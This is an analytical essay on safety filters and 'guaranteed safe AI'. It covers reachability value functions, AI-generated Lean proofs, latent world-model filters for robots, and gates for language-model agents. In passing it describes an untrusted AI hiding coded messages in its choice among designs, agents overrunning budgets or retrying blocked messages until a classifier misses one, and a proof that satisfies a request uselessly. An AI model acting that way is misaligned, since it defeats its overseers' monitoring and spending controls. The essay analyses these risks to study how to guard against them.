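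A safety check based on a simplified model can miss threats that the model leaves out. Ammann suggests, for example, checking every protein a virus codes for against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus enter a cell, the virus cannot infect a person. The check needs only a patch of cell membrane 100 nanometres in radius, although Ammann accepts that it is too hard at present. It would also ban some useful gene therapies. However, Dickson had already pointed out that someone could insert harmful DNA directly into a cell without needing a viral protein. The check would miss this, just as the braking model misses a lorry that reverses toward the car.

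In a comment on Ammann's essay, Omohundro proposes a much simpler check. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the DNA synthesiser would print only those. Engineers wouldn't need a model of the human body to prove that the machine's software follows the list. The board would make all the biological judgements, and the proof wouldn't cover them.

The filter weakens the claim that a guarantee needs an exact model, but supports the claim that nobody can prove that a model covers everything the real world might do. It cannot settle whether a useful model of viruses or public opinion is possible, because such filters protect only machines with a few state variables.

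### Whether anyone can specify harm

A program can cause harm without doing anything that looks harmful. A commenter on Dickson's post imagines software that exchanges ordinary messages with a remote database server and happens to trigger an unknown bug in it. Programmers can prove that their own software behaves as they intended, but to prove that it is no threat to anything else, they would first have to write down every way the rest of the world can break. They could instead forbid all outside effects, but that would make the software useless.

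Dickson makes a similar point about disinformation. A real photograph shown out of context can mislead people, so requiring a chatbot to say only true things would not prevent the harm.

Ammann largely accepts this for chatbots and considers natural language too open for a formal definition of safety. For power grids, supply chains and similar systems, Ammann proposes listing the states the system must not enter instead of trying to specify everything people value. People could use AI tools to look for surprising consequences of a draft specification before anyone relies on it. Ammann adds that other approaches to AI safety also have to deal with the gap between what people want and what they manage to specify, and that a written specification at least lets outsiders inspect the attempt.

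Evidence from the filter cannot settle this dispute, because the filter's designers chose failures that are easy to define, such as hitting a wall. The filter does show that premise 2 depends on premise 1, because an engineer cannot forbid a rear collision if the model leaves out the lorry behind. The database example has the same problem on a much larger scale, because the specification would need a variable for every system the software might disturb.

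### Finding the proof

The third premise looked doubtful in 2024 because engineers wanted to verify such large objects. The other critique that Ammann singles out is Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and Ammann quotes him as calling the weights of large AI models "completely intractable to reason about". Ammann mostly agrees, and says that nobody in the programme plans to prove theorems about those weights. Instead, the verifier would check what the AI system proposes to do against a separate world model, which might contain some small neural networks.

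A safety filter does the same, because its proof covers any ordinary controller and nobody has to examine the controller's weights. But the difficulty returns when engineers use a network for V. Solanki and colleagues could verify only a tiny one, which suggests that "small" would have to mean far smaller than the networks engineers actually use for V.

Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, considers the limits fundamental and reports a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Omohundro has a good answer to worst-case results in general, which is that engineers can choose to build systems that are easy to verify and don't have to verify every possible system.

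Checking a proof can also be much easier than finding it. Omohundro wants an untrusted AI system to supply both a solution and a proof, which a simple "gatekeeper" program then checks. For the car, for example, someone has to think of V = p − v²/10, but then a line of algebra shows that full braking keeps V from falling. Nobody has found an equally short proof for a large network. The verifier may have to go through millions of small regions of states, and checking the result could take nearly as long as producing it.

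Ammann also suggests reducing the work by verifying the AI system's actions over only a short time. In a design called black-box simplex, the advanced controller keeps control as long as the backup could still bring the machine to safety after the next two steps. For the car with readings every 0.1 seconds, that means looking 0.2 seconds ahead. Dickson had said that engineers could at best hope for guarantees "over short periods of time", and Ammann replies that short periods may be enough. They are enough for the advanced controller, but the backup still needs a proof for the whole four-second stop from 20 m/s. Otherwise the car brakes too late, as the one with the two-second value function did.

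The filter's record supports the objection when V is a large network and weakens it when engineers can find a formula for V. AI systems may change this, because they have become very good at finding proofs.

### What AI-written proofs change

Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, recalls a 2005 estimate that it took a working week to turn one page of an undergraduate textbook into a proof that a computer could check. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The 166-page paper came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Willison quotes OpenAI as saying that AI agents found the solution in about 88 hours and that its GPT‑6 Astra model took another 17 hours to produce the Lean proof.

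Cook guesses that a research page takes 20 times as much work as a textbook page, which puts the human effort at 132,800 hours. He concludes that the cost has fallen by four orders of magnitude. This is probably an overestimate, because it compares working hours with elapsed time and ignores the cost of the computers. One reader of Cook's post estimates that the computing cost as much as 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time, which would make the saving about thirteenfold, still a large change.

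A month later, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results on many more open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) counts 372, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI gave the model. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372, and 42% come with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised another 14, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

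This counts against Dickson's prediction that major AI support for formal verification would come only with superintelligence, if at all. Ammann had expected AI to become useful much sooner, pointing to rapid progress on a standard set of test problems, where the best success rate rose from 26% to 63% in a year. Ammann was right about finding proofs. But Dickson had already granted that AI would probably help with proofs. His doubts were mainly about models, specifications and data, and a proof about fluid equations gives no evidence about whether AI can supply those.

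A computer-checked proof may also prove something other than what people think. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. Checking the match is easier for some results than for others. One of the most important results, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, has a formal statement of only nine lines that uses a standard definition.

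Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how a formal proof can fail to match the argument it is meant to translate. They asked an AI system to translate into Lean a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, while the original expression is 1. The system returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean accepted it even though the original argument was wrong.

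Bastounis and colleagues found milder mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. Another estimate has a different bound and a different argument in the Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) says the problem is unlikely to be fatal and reports OpenAI's view that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

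A small change to an assumption in a safety proof could kill someone. Suppose an engineer asks an AI system to prove the car safe for disturbances of up to 1 m/s², but the formal statement assumes a limit of only 0.5 m/s². Lean would accept the proof. At 20 m/s, the filter would start braking 36.4 m from the wall, and under a disturbance of 1 m/s² the car would hit the wall at 6 m/s. An engineer can catch this error by reading the formal statement, without following the proof. The statement is short for the car, but for a power grid it could run to thousands of lines, and reading it would become the hard part.

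An AI system could also satisfy the request in a useless way. Any function that passes the two tests for a subsolution is safe to use as V, even if an untrusted system proposed it. But the constant −7 passes both tests and labels every state unsafe. The engineer would also have to require, for example, that V be positive whenever the car is at least 60 m from the wall and travelling at 20 m/s or less.

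If the request is careful, proofs that are easy to produce could help a great deal. An AI system might find a simple formula for a machine with 13 state variables, where engineers now need a network that nobody can verify. Nobody has shown this yet, and skill at mathematical proofs may not carry over to messy engineering models. Engineers could also repeat the analysis for a hundred different disturbance bounds and see which assumptions matter most, but none of those proofs would establish the true bound. A reader of Cook's post points out that verification can show whether a system matches its specification, but not whether the specification is right.

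Bastounis and colleagues argue that even translating words into symbols has no general solution. In their analysis, resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will eventually stop), which no program can solve. This is again a worst-case result, and people do translate particular theorems correctly, but a requirement like "the car must not harm anyone" is much more ambiguous than most theorems.

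### How much caution costs

Even if the first three premises hold, a guarantee can be so cautious that the system is not worth using. Hatfield-Dodds argues that AI confined to verified tools would be uncompetitive. In the comments on Ammann's essay, a critic who had been offered co-authorship of the 2024 paper doubts that a world model can be both sound and informative enough to be useful. Another commenter asks what share of economically valuable work would remain if people used AI only where they could verify the results, but nobody in the exchange gives a figure.

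An untrusted AI system might hide messages in its answers, for instance by choosing between two equally good designs according to a code. To prevent this, Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system could then convey at most one bit, by answering or refusing to answer. But most engineering problems have many good answers, so they could not meet this requirement. If the rule allowed the system to choose among 1,024 acceptable designs, its choice could carry a 10-bit message.

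Filters make the drawbacks of caution measurable. In the pursuit game, Paudel and Borquez's filter prevented most collisions but intervened in more than 90% of runs. The test was deliberately difficult, and intervention rates from such tests are weak evidence of how intrusive a filter would be in everyday use.

Lap times are a better measure. The extra allowance for tyre grip made Sahin and colleagues' simulated racing car only about 3% to 8% slower, which many people would accept for a safer car.

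The car-and-wall example shows why the cost can stay low for a long time and then rise suddenly. If the driver can see only 40 m ahead, the highest safe speed is

√(2 × (6 − D) × 40)

where D is the assumed limit on the disturbance in m/s². With a limit of 1, the car can travel at 20 m/s. Tripling the limit to 3 still allows 15.5 m/s. At 5 the car has to slow to 8.9 m/s, and at 6 it can't move. Wang and colleagues' pendulum lost all its safe states in the same way.

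The evidence from filters therefore weakens the claim that guarantees always make a system useless, but it supports the narrower objection that they do so when the uncertainty is about as large as the system's power to correct for it. Ammann's choice of domains fits this. A grid operator usually has reserves and knows roughly how large a failure they can cover, whereas an AI system that gives advice has no comparable reserve.

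Ammann argues that even narrow uses could matter a great deal, especially if AI makes it easy to verify the software that runs critical infrastructure. The critic in the comments would welcome better software security but says it isn't really an AI safety agenda. A third commenter disagrees, because secure computers would make it harder to steal a powerful AI model. The filter provides no evidence about whether software security counts as AI safety.

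### Whether the word "guaranteed" misleads

People may hear "guaranteed safe" and forget the conditions. In the discussion under Ammann's essay, one researcher who works on guaranteed safe AI calls the name a misnomer if the method is only one imperfect layer of protection among several. The critic quoted above goes further and says run-time monitoring would be pointless if anyone really believed the guarantee.

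This last argument fails because a monitor checks whether the theorem's conditions hold, so a person can trust the theorem completely and still want a monitor. For example, when a fan came on near Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor, the filter's proof was still valid, but its conditions no longer held.

The more serious worry is that people will trust a guarantee without checking its conditions. Some defenders reply that nobody is promising perfection. Martinez Suñe, answering Dickson, notes that the 2024 paper doesn't rely on a failure rate of 0% and that a specification can include probabilities. This is true, but a probabilistic guarantee can mislead people just as easily. The 98.9% guarantee in the pursuit game is correct, but it is easily mistaken for a guarantee about whole runs.

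Ammann has a better reply, which is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and this one at least makes them explicit so that other people can challenge them. Borquez's proof that his robot would never collide assumed a fallback that could change at any instant, but the robot's could change only once per sampling period. Anyone could have checked the assumption against that period, but the problem was exposed only when the robot collided in simulation. Here the filter case supports the objection, because explicit assumptions help only if someone compares them with the machine.

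A correct proof may also describe a different machine from the one in use. Dickson asks how the buyer of a DNA synthesiser would know that its circuits match those in the proof, and how the user of an online chatbot would know which system is answering. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and hardware that reveals tampering. This would work well for the filter's software, because a digital signature can show that the car is using the approved V, but a signature can't show that the brake pads are the ones engineers tested or that they haven't worn out. Dickson concludes that guarantees for physical systems will need intensive, continuous inspections. The filter example supports the need for inspections, but for a car, checking the brakes at regular intervals might be enough.

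### What testing and proof each establish

Testing can create false confidence too. Suppose engineers make 300 emergency stops from 20 m/s with the braking filter, and the car never hits the wall. They can then say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such stops end in a collision. But this bound applies to later stops only if they resemble the tests in many ways, including weather, tyres, load and driver, and the engineers may not have recorded all of these conditions.

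| What might happen | Do the 300 stops cover it? | Does the proof cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The worst combination of slope and wind within 1 m/s² | Only if it occurred | Yes |
| A new ordinary controller | Only if it leads to similar stops | Yes |
| A stop from 30 m/s | No | Yes, if the assumptions hold at that speed |
| A delay in the brakes that the model leaves out | Yes, if the delay was present in the tests | No |
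| A computer error that nobody thought of | Yes, if it occurred often enough | No |
| Rain | Only if it rained | Only if the bounds allow for rain |

Testing includes things nobody thought to put in the model, while a proof covers rare combinations that may never come up in a test. In the filter literature, Lin and colleagues' reachability analysis found dangerous states that random simulations of their rover had missed, and tests of Borquez's robot found dangerous states that the reachability analysis had missed.

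A proof also makes a failed test more informative. If the car hits the wall in a test and the proof is valid, at least one of the proof's six conditions must have been false during that stop. Engineers can check the recorded braking force, sensor readings and delays to find out which, and then correct the model or the machine.

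## Filters built on learned world models

All the filters described so far represent the machine by variables that people chose, such as distance and speed. Nobody knows which variables to choose for a robot lifting an open bag of sweets. An engineer would have to model how the plastic folds and the sweets slide over one another, then write a formula for the states in which a spill is unavoidable. A spill that has already happened is easier to identify, because anyone can see from a photograph whether there are sweets on the table.

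*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a neural network to find the variables instead. Its "latent safety filter" computes a value function from recorded images and labels, without equations of motion. This makes it attractive for spills, soft objects and toppling piles, where failure is easier to recognize in an image than to define mathematically.

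### How a latent safety filter works

The filter has four learned parts.

1. An encoder compresses the camera images and the robot's joint readings into a latent state z, a list of numbers with no assigned meaning. In the simulations by Nakamura and colleagues, z has 544 numbers.
2. A transition network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. Together with the encoder, it forms a latent world model.
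3. A classifier ℓ(z), fitted to images that people have labelled, is negative for failure and positive otherwise. It takes the place of the margin l.
4. Reinforcement learning approximates V by trial and error inside the model's predictions, so the robot doesn't have to spill anything more during this stage.

The value function satisfies

V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over actions a of E[V(z')] }

where z' is the predicted next latent state and E is the average over the model's predictions. As in the original equation, either the worst moment is now or it lies ahead. At run time, the filter predicts the result of the proposed action one step ahead. If V is too low there, it applies the action with the highest V instead.

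In one test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. In one failed run, V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier reported failure at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 runs, the filter cut the share with a toppled block from 36% to 20%.

For the sweets, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 runs of a real robot arm, including 1,000 of random movement and 150 deliberate spills. They then trained a controller to lift the bag by the wrong end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single sweet. The improvement is large, but 4 spills in 15 lifts are compatible with a true spill rate from about 8% to 55%. The same filter also protected a human operator and left a competent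 controller's performance unchanged, so it kept one useful property of the original, that it can be used with any controller.

The learned filter could be compared with an exact solution only for a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle. A filter given images and the car's heading misclassified 2.4% of states, compared with 1.9% for a learned filter given the true position. The image-based filter kept the car safe for 240 of 250 starting states, whereas an exact filter would have done so for all 250.

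### What becomes of the six conditions

**The model class** is whatever the transition network has learned. The filter for the sweets was trained only on red Skittles bags. It also worked with green and purple ones, but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer and feel like paper. With one of them, it intervened before the spill but couldn't stop it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the M&M's and Skittles bags as similar, while the transition network had learned only how a Skittles bag moves. This is plausible but hard to check, because the numbers in a latent state have no physical units. When a car hits the wall, by contrast, an engineer can compare its recorded deceleration with the assumed 6 m/s².

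**The disturbance bound** is missing altogether, because the equation averages over predictions. Suppose an action leads to a state with V = 0.5 nine times in ten and to certain failure, with V = −1, the tenth time. The average is 0.35, so the filter lets the action through. To add a bound D, an engineer would have to decide how far a latent state could be pushed, in units with no physical meaning. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by keeping a physics simulator and varying the mass and friction of the object in the robot's grip. But this requires a simulator that handles the object well, and engineers don't have one for the bag of sweets.

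**The state estimate** comes from the encoder. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) calls the set of true states that share one latent state a "fibre". A filter that reads only the latent state must treat every state on a fibre the same way, even if the bag is about to spill in one and not in another. Sometimes the image lacks the information needed to tell the states apart, as with the glass door and the open doorway. In other cases the encoder discards it, because a network can learn to predict its own next latent state well without keeping what matters for safety. A second encoder, trained on safety labels, can keep the information that the first discards. Mootz and colleagues compared three designs in a simulated navigation task, and this one refused the fewest safe actions.

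To extend a proof about latent states to the real robot, an engineer needs one margin for the model's prediction error and another for how much safety varies among true states that the model maps to the same latent state. Computing either margin requires the true state, which the robot doesn't have.

**The computed V** has the approximation errors of any large network and one error built in. To make the solution unique, Nakamura and colleagues discount the future by a factor γ slightly below 1:

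V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min { ℓ(z), max over a of E[V(z')] }

The undiscounted V never exceeds ℓ, so mixing in some of ℓ can only raise the value, which can make an unsafe state look safe. Suppose the classifier outputs 1 until an unavoidable failure k steps away, and −1 from then on. The discounted value is then 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.95, this is positive whenever the failure is 14 or more steps away, even though the robot can no longer avoid it. With γ = 0.9999, it is positive only when the failure is more than about 6,900 steps away. A threshold above zero helps, and Nakamura and colleagues use 0.3 on the real arm.

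**Timing** changes least. The real arm's filter runs 15 times a second and has to act in time like any other.

**The failure set** is now defined by a classifier, which can be wrong about images unlike those that people labelled. Derajić's filters for robot navigation instead compute V as the measured distance to the obstacles minus a learned correction that is never negative, so no state inside a represented obstacle counts as safe, however badly the network has learned. With a latent filter, the same construction would only keep V no higher than the classifier's output, so if the classifier misses a spill, V can also count it as safe.

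### Avoiding unfamiliar states

A learned model can also predict impossible events in situations missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a model of a car trained on images that never showed the car entering a forbidden rectangle. The model predicted that a car entering the rectangle would jump to a safe place outside it. A filter trained on such predictions learns to treat entering the rectangle as safe.

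Their filter, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar transitions as failures. Engineers call them "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike the training data. Several networks predict the next latent state, and the filter measures their disagreement, q. The measure leaves out randomness that the networks agree about. If all of them predict that a tower will fall left or right with equal probability, q is low, but if each is sure of a different direction, q is high. The new margin is

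min { ℓ(z), κ(ε − q) }

with a scale factor κ and a threshold ε. It is negative if the classifier reports failure or if q exceeds ε. The reachability computation then makes the robot avoid unfamiliar situations early, while it still has a familiar way out. A detector that only raised an alarm on arrival couldn't do this.

It matters that q measures the transition rather than the predicted state. In the car example, the made-up state looked familiar, and only the jump to it was strange.

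Seo and colleagues report that UNISafe detected danger early in simulation and on a real arm pulling blocks from a Jenga tower. They set ε by conformal prediction, using only familiar recordings, because nobody has a representative sample of situations the robot has never encountered. This guarantees that familiar transitions pass the test with a chosen probability, but a detector that passed everything would also meet that guarantee. Networks trained on the same data can also give the same wrong answer, as with Wang and colleagues' pendulum.

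*When World Models Lie* (2026) instead adjusts the filter during operation. The method compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder later produces, widens a set of states around the prediction according to the errors, and uses the lowest V in that set. The filter can therefore respond to a bag that behaves oddly, but only after the model has mispredicted its behaviour. Using the lowest V also has the flaw described for tyre grip, because there may be no single action that is safe for every state in the set.

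### A disturbance made of alternative predictions

Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, bring back the second player of the game. In their method, LUCID, the disturbance replaces the model's prediction with a worse one that is still plausible. Let f be the predicted distribution of the next latent state for a given state and action. The disturbance may choose any distribution g that meets two limits:

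D_KL(g ‖ f) ≤ ε_KL

P(s(z') > ε_OOD) ≤ α, for z' drawn from g

The first uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under g of log(g/f), which measures how far g departs from f. When there are only a few possible outcomes, the disturbance needs a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69, to make an outcome certain that the model considers 50% likely. For an outcome with a probability of 1%, it needs ln 100, or 4.6. The radius ε_KL therefore determines how unlikely an outcome the disturbance can force. If the model gives an outcome zero probability, no radius is large enough. Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that LUCID cannot recover outcomes the model never learned to represent.

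The second limit stops the disturbance from choosing unfamiliar latent states, identified by a high score s. Without it, the disturbance can choose states that match no physical situation, such as a block falling in an impossible way, and almost every action then looks dangerous. The limit therefore makes the filter less cautious, whereas UNISafe makes it more cautious by adding unfamiliar states to the failure set. If the score wrongly rejects a rare but real accident, the filter ignores that accident. LUCID also includes UNISafe's penalty, so it relies on detectors both to limit the disturbance and to penalize unfamiliar states.

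The value function becomes

V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over a, min over g, of E[V(z')] }

which has the maximum and minimum in the right order, since one action has to work against every permitted g. Seo and Bajcsy prove that if the true latent dynamics lie in the set, the exact solution never overestimates safety under those dynamics. This is the inclusion condition again, stated for latent states. In practice they train one network to act and another to choose g, and enforce the limits only by penalties. The second network may miss the worst case or stray outside the set.

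They choose ε_KL using recorded runs not used in training. At each step, they measure the divergence between the distribution the encoder gives after seeing the next image and the one the model predicted before it. They then set ε_KL from the largest divergence in each run, as Jahanshahi and Chen do with estimation errors, and set ε_OOD the same way. For the car described next, they used 1,000 runs and a permitted miss rate of 1%.

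### The car whose steering flips

Seo and Bajcsy first tested LUCID on a simulated car that drives at constant speed toward an obstacle with a radius of 0.25 m. At every step, a hidden disturbance may reverse the steering, so a command to turn left turns the car right. The exact answer is easy to find because any turn could become a turn toward the obstacle, which makes driving straight the best action.

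The world model was trained on images of 4,000 random runs, with no explicit information about the reversals. The table compares the filters with the exact solution. For the last column, Seo and Bajcsy ran each filter on 1,000 action sequences, half of which would fail under the worst disturbance.

| Filter | Unsafe states labelled safe | Safe states labelled unsafe | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
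| Average prediction | 13.0% | 0.6% | 11.4% |
| Worst of 10 sampled predictions | 2.6% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| LUCID | 4.6% | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| LUCID, no limit on unfamiliar states | 0.1% | 38.1% | – |
| LUCID, half the radius | 13.6% | 1.1% | – |
| LUCID, twice the radius | 2.2% | 12.6% | – |

The calibrated radius was sensible here, since halving or doubling it made the filter clearly worse in one direction or the other. But calibration didn't make V sound. The filter still labelled 4.6% of unsafe states safe, even though the set was calibrated to cover 99% of runs.

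In a harder simulation, an arm tilted one block so that another slid off it onto a third, and the sliding block's mass and friction varied between runs. One controller failed in 54% of runs both without a filter and with a filter based on average predictions, but in only 19% with LUCID. Seo and Bajcsy also replayed 100 successful human demonstrations under 20 physical settings each. With LUCID, 77 of the demonstrations did not fail under any setting, compared with 10 without a filter. But the share of replays that completed the task rose only from 33% to 34%, so most of the prevented failures became runs that neither failed nor completed the task. This filter used γ = 0.95, so the discount may also have kept it from detecting failures further ahead.

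### Serving a fried egg

In the hardware test, a robot arm had to slide a sunny-side-up egg from a spatula onto a plate without dropping it or turning it over.

Seo and Bajcsy left the spatula bare or covered it with one of two kinds of tape to imitate differences in oil and wear. The filter had no direct information about the surface. Seo and Bajcsy trained the world model on 900 runs by human operators, with every frame labelled, and calibrated it on 50 more.

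They then replayed 50 recorded runs on each of the three surfaces. Of those 50 runs, 30 had originally failed. LUCID reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. The 44% is probably the rate with a filter based on average predictions, because about 60% of the replays should have failed without any filter. The 150 replays repeat only 50 action sequences, so they are weaker evidence than 150 separate attempts.

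A second experiment used LUCID for "policy steering". A general-purpose robot controller proposed eight short sequences of actions, and the system chose the one with the best outcome under the pessimistic predictions. Task success rose from 7 of 20 trials (35%) to 14 of 20 (70%). If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would still appear about 6% of the time. Steering lacks the filter's fallback, so if all eight proposals would drop the egg, the robot still carries out one of them.

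### What the calibration guarantees

The guarantee for ε_KL applies to a new run that comes from the same process as the calibration runs and is no longer than they are. With probability at least 1 − α, the encoder's distribution for the next latent state is within divergence ε_KL of the model's prediction at every step of that run. The guarantee for ε_OOD has the same form, so with α = 1% for each, both hold on at least 98% of runs.

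This guarantee applies to whole runs, but its probability is averaged over calibration sets as well as runs. With 50 calibration runs, the highest probability it can guarantee is 50/51, or 98%. According to a formula that Seo and Bajcsy prove for independent runs, one calibration set in twenty would give a true coverage below about 94%.

As with Jahanshahi and Chen's calibration, the finished filter changes the process that produces the runs. Human operators made the recordings of the egg, but in use a trained controller moves the arm and the filter overrides it. The override matters most in situations where operators may have made few recordings. Recalibrating on runs with the finished filter would reduce the mismatch.

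Even if every run resembled the calibration runs, the guarantee would cover only how well the outputs of two networks, the encoder and the transition model, match. If neither network represents a film of oil, their outputs can match perfectly while the egg slides off. The guarantee also doesn't cover the classifier, the computed V or the fallback, so "98% of runs" doesn't bound how often the egg is dropped.

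Filters built on learned world models keep only the form of the original theorem's computation, a game whose value determines when the filter overrides whatever controller it is paired with. In experiments, these filters reduced failures. There is no proof that the learned model contains the real system, and Nakamura and colleagues say that their implementation lacks formal assurances. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, calls such filters "indispensable empirical safeguards even without strict analytic guarantees". On the ranking by Dalrymple and colleagues, a latent world model counts as a trained black-box simulator, one level above no model.

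### When a statistical bound may be enough

Statistics may be enough for some tasks. Mootz and colleagues prove a bound closer to what the operator wants to know. The bound requires a backup that can bring the robot safely to rest from every recoverable state, for example by holding the spatula level. An action is a "hazard" if the backup could no longer recover after it. Engineers collect hazards, score each with a learned classifier, and set the threshold so that a new hazard gets through with probability at most δ. For δ = 1%, they need at least 99 hazards.

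The bound holds for any encoder and classifier fixed in advance, however poor, because poor ones lead the filter to refuse more safe actions rather than accept more hazards. It covers one action at a time, so the risks must be added up over a serving. If the controller proposes two hazards per serving on average, the robot has at most a 2% chance per serving of leaving the recoverable states. This assumes that the hazards at every step resemble those in the calibration set and that the backup works as described.

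A canteen robot that serves 500 eggs a day could meet those assumptions reasonably well. It repeats one task with the same tools, and a dropped egg does little harm. At a failure rate of 2%, it would drop about 10 eggs a day. If a new spatula doubled the rate, staff who kept a careful count would notice within days and could have the filter recalibrated, so a proof about the physics of eggs would add little.

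The argument weakens as the harm grows. An operator might accept only one missed hazard in a million from a kitchen robot that pours boiling water near people. By the same formula, calibration would require 999,999 recorded hazards, all typical of the kitchen where the robot will work.

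## Language-model agents and other open-ended systems

A language-model agent acts by writing text, whereas the robot that serves eggs can act only by moving its arm. The model reads its instructions and the results so far, then writes its next action, such as a command to run a program, send a message or place an order. Software carries out the action and adds the result to the text, and the cycle repeats. A filter could sit between the model and this software, as it does between a car's controller and the brakes, but it would need a state, a margin and a fallback.

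### An agent with a spending limit

Suppose an agent buys office supplies and has to keep its monthly spending below $500. The state is two numbers in a ledger, the amount c that sellers have already charged and the maximum amount r that open orders may still cost. The control is the decision to place an order. The disturbance is anything that makes the final charge differ from the quoted price, such as shipping or an exchange rate. The margin is 500 − c, and the fallback is to refuse every new order.

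Under the fallback, c can grow only through the open orders, so in the worst case it ends at c + r. The smallest margin is therefore

V = 500 − c − r

and r plays the part of the car's braking distance. Suppose sellers have charged $380, and one open order, quoted at $60, may cost up to 10% more. The margin is $120, but V is only 500 − 380 − 66 = $54. The filter refuses a $50 order, which could cost $55, and allows one for $45, which could cost $49.50.

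The proof is as short as the one for the car. The filter approves an order only if V would stay positive after setting aside the order's highest possible cost. When the seller charges that amount or less, the money moves from r to c, and V does not fall. Nothing else changes the ledger, so spending stays below $500 whichever model places the orders, even one that an attacker controls.

The purchasing agent has one advantage over the car in that software can enforce its disturbance bound, because a bank can decline any charge above the reserved amount. The car's bound is only an estimate, and the wind can exceed it.

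Other conditions can still fail. If two copies of the agent check the ledger at the same moment, both read $54 and place a $45 order each, and total spending can reach $545. The filter therefore has to check V and reserve the money in one indivisible step. *Token Budgets* (2026) lists 63 incidents in which agents overran a budget and proposes a safeguard that uses the type system of the programming language Rust. It also explains that code outside the protected program can bypass the budget, and that a crafted input can make a call to a language model cost more than estimated.

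### A rule with no state variable

A further rule, that the agent must never mislead the seller, would depend on what the seller believes, which no ledger records. Suppose the agent writes that another shop sells the same chair for $40. This is true, but that shop has none in stock. Some people would call the message misleading, and others ordinary bargaining. A filter could check that every price the agent mentions comes from a page the agent has read, but this message would pass that check.

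Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which rules a filter can enforce, using the example of an assistant that sends emails and transfers money. Enforcing a daily cap on transfers to each recipient takes only a counter and a trustworthy clock. Enforcing a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients requires judging whether a text contains personal data, and that judgement can be wrong.

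Ray proves that a gate can enforce a rule without blocking compliant actions only if every violation happens at a definite moment that the gate can detect from the actions so far. A rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment fails this test, because the gate may either allow a payment that is never confirmed or block one that the agent would have confirmed.

To catch misleading messages, an engineer could train a classifier as the judge and set its threshold statistically. Ray shows that for any given information, there is a best possible trade-off between missed violations and false alarms, and no combination of judges with the same information can beat it. This result assumes that blocking one message doesn't affect the next, but an agent may rewrite a blocked message and try again. If the judge misses 5% of misleading messages, independently each time, the probability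 that at least one of ten attempts gets past it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Ray therefore warns that tests without the gate may not predict how the agent and the gate will behave together.

### Conversations as a game

*Human-AI Safety*, by Bajcsy and Fisac, extends the reachability game to any interaction between a person and an AI system. The state is the AI system's internal representation of the interaction, the control is the AI system's next message or action, and the person is the second player. The disturbance bound becomes the set of actions the person might take next.

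In one example, a child asks a chatbot for help with preparing food. Telling the child to take a bowl does no immediate harm, but the child may then put a metal bowl in the microwave. The message has to be safe for every action in the set, so the filter would change it to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that designers could leave reckless behaviour, such as a harmful action by someone who knows its consequences, out of the set so that it doesn't rule out almost every message. But a malicious user would deliberately break the assumption that people don't behave this way.

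Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem has the same form as the one for machines and holds for anything the person does within the bound. However, its failure set contains the states in which the AI system judges that harm may have occurred. If the system mistakes a metal bowl for a plastic one, the microwave can catch fire and the theorem still holds. They expect designers to be limited to statistical assurances for the foreseeable future.

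### A guardrail that learns from consequences

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), including Bajcsy and Fisac, built a filter of this kind, which they call a guardrail. They used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to estimate V for each possible action from a text description of the situation and to propose a fallback. They tested the guardrail in three simulations.

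In the first, a language model steers a car past two obstacles by answering multiple-choice questions. When the guardrail did all the steering, the car reached its goal in 77% of runs and failed in 19%. A similar guardrail that received the car's exact position succeeded in 85%. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the best of the general-purpose models without special training, succeeded in 40%. But the guardrail recognised only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback could not recover.

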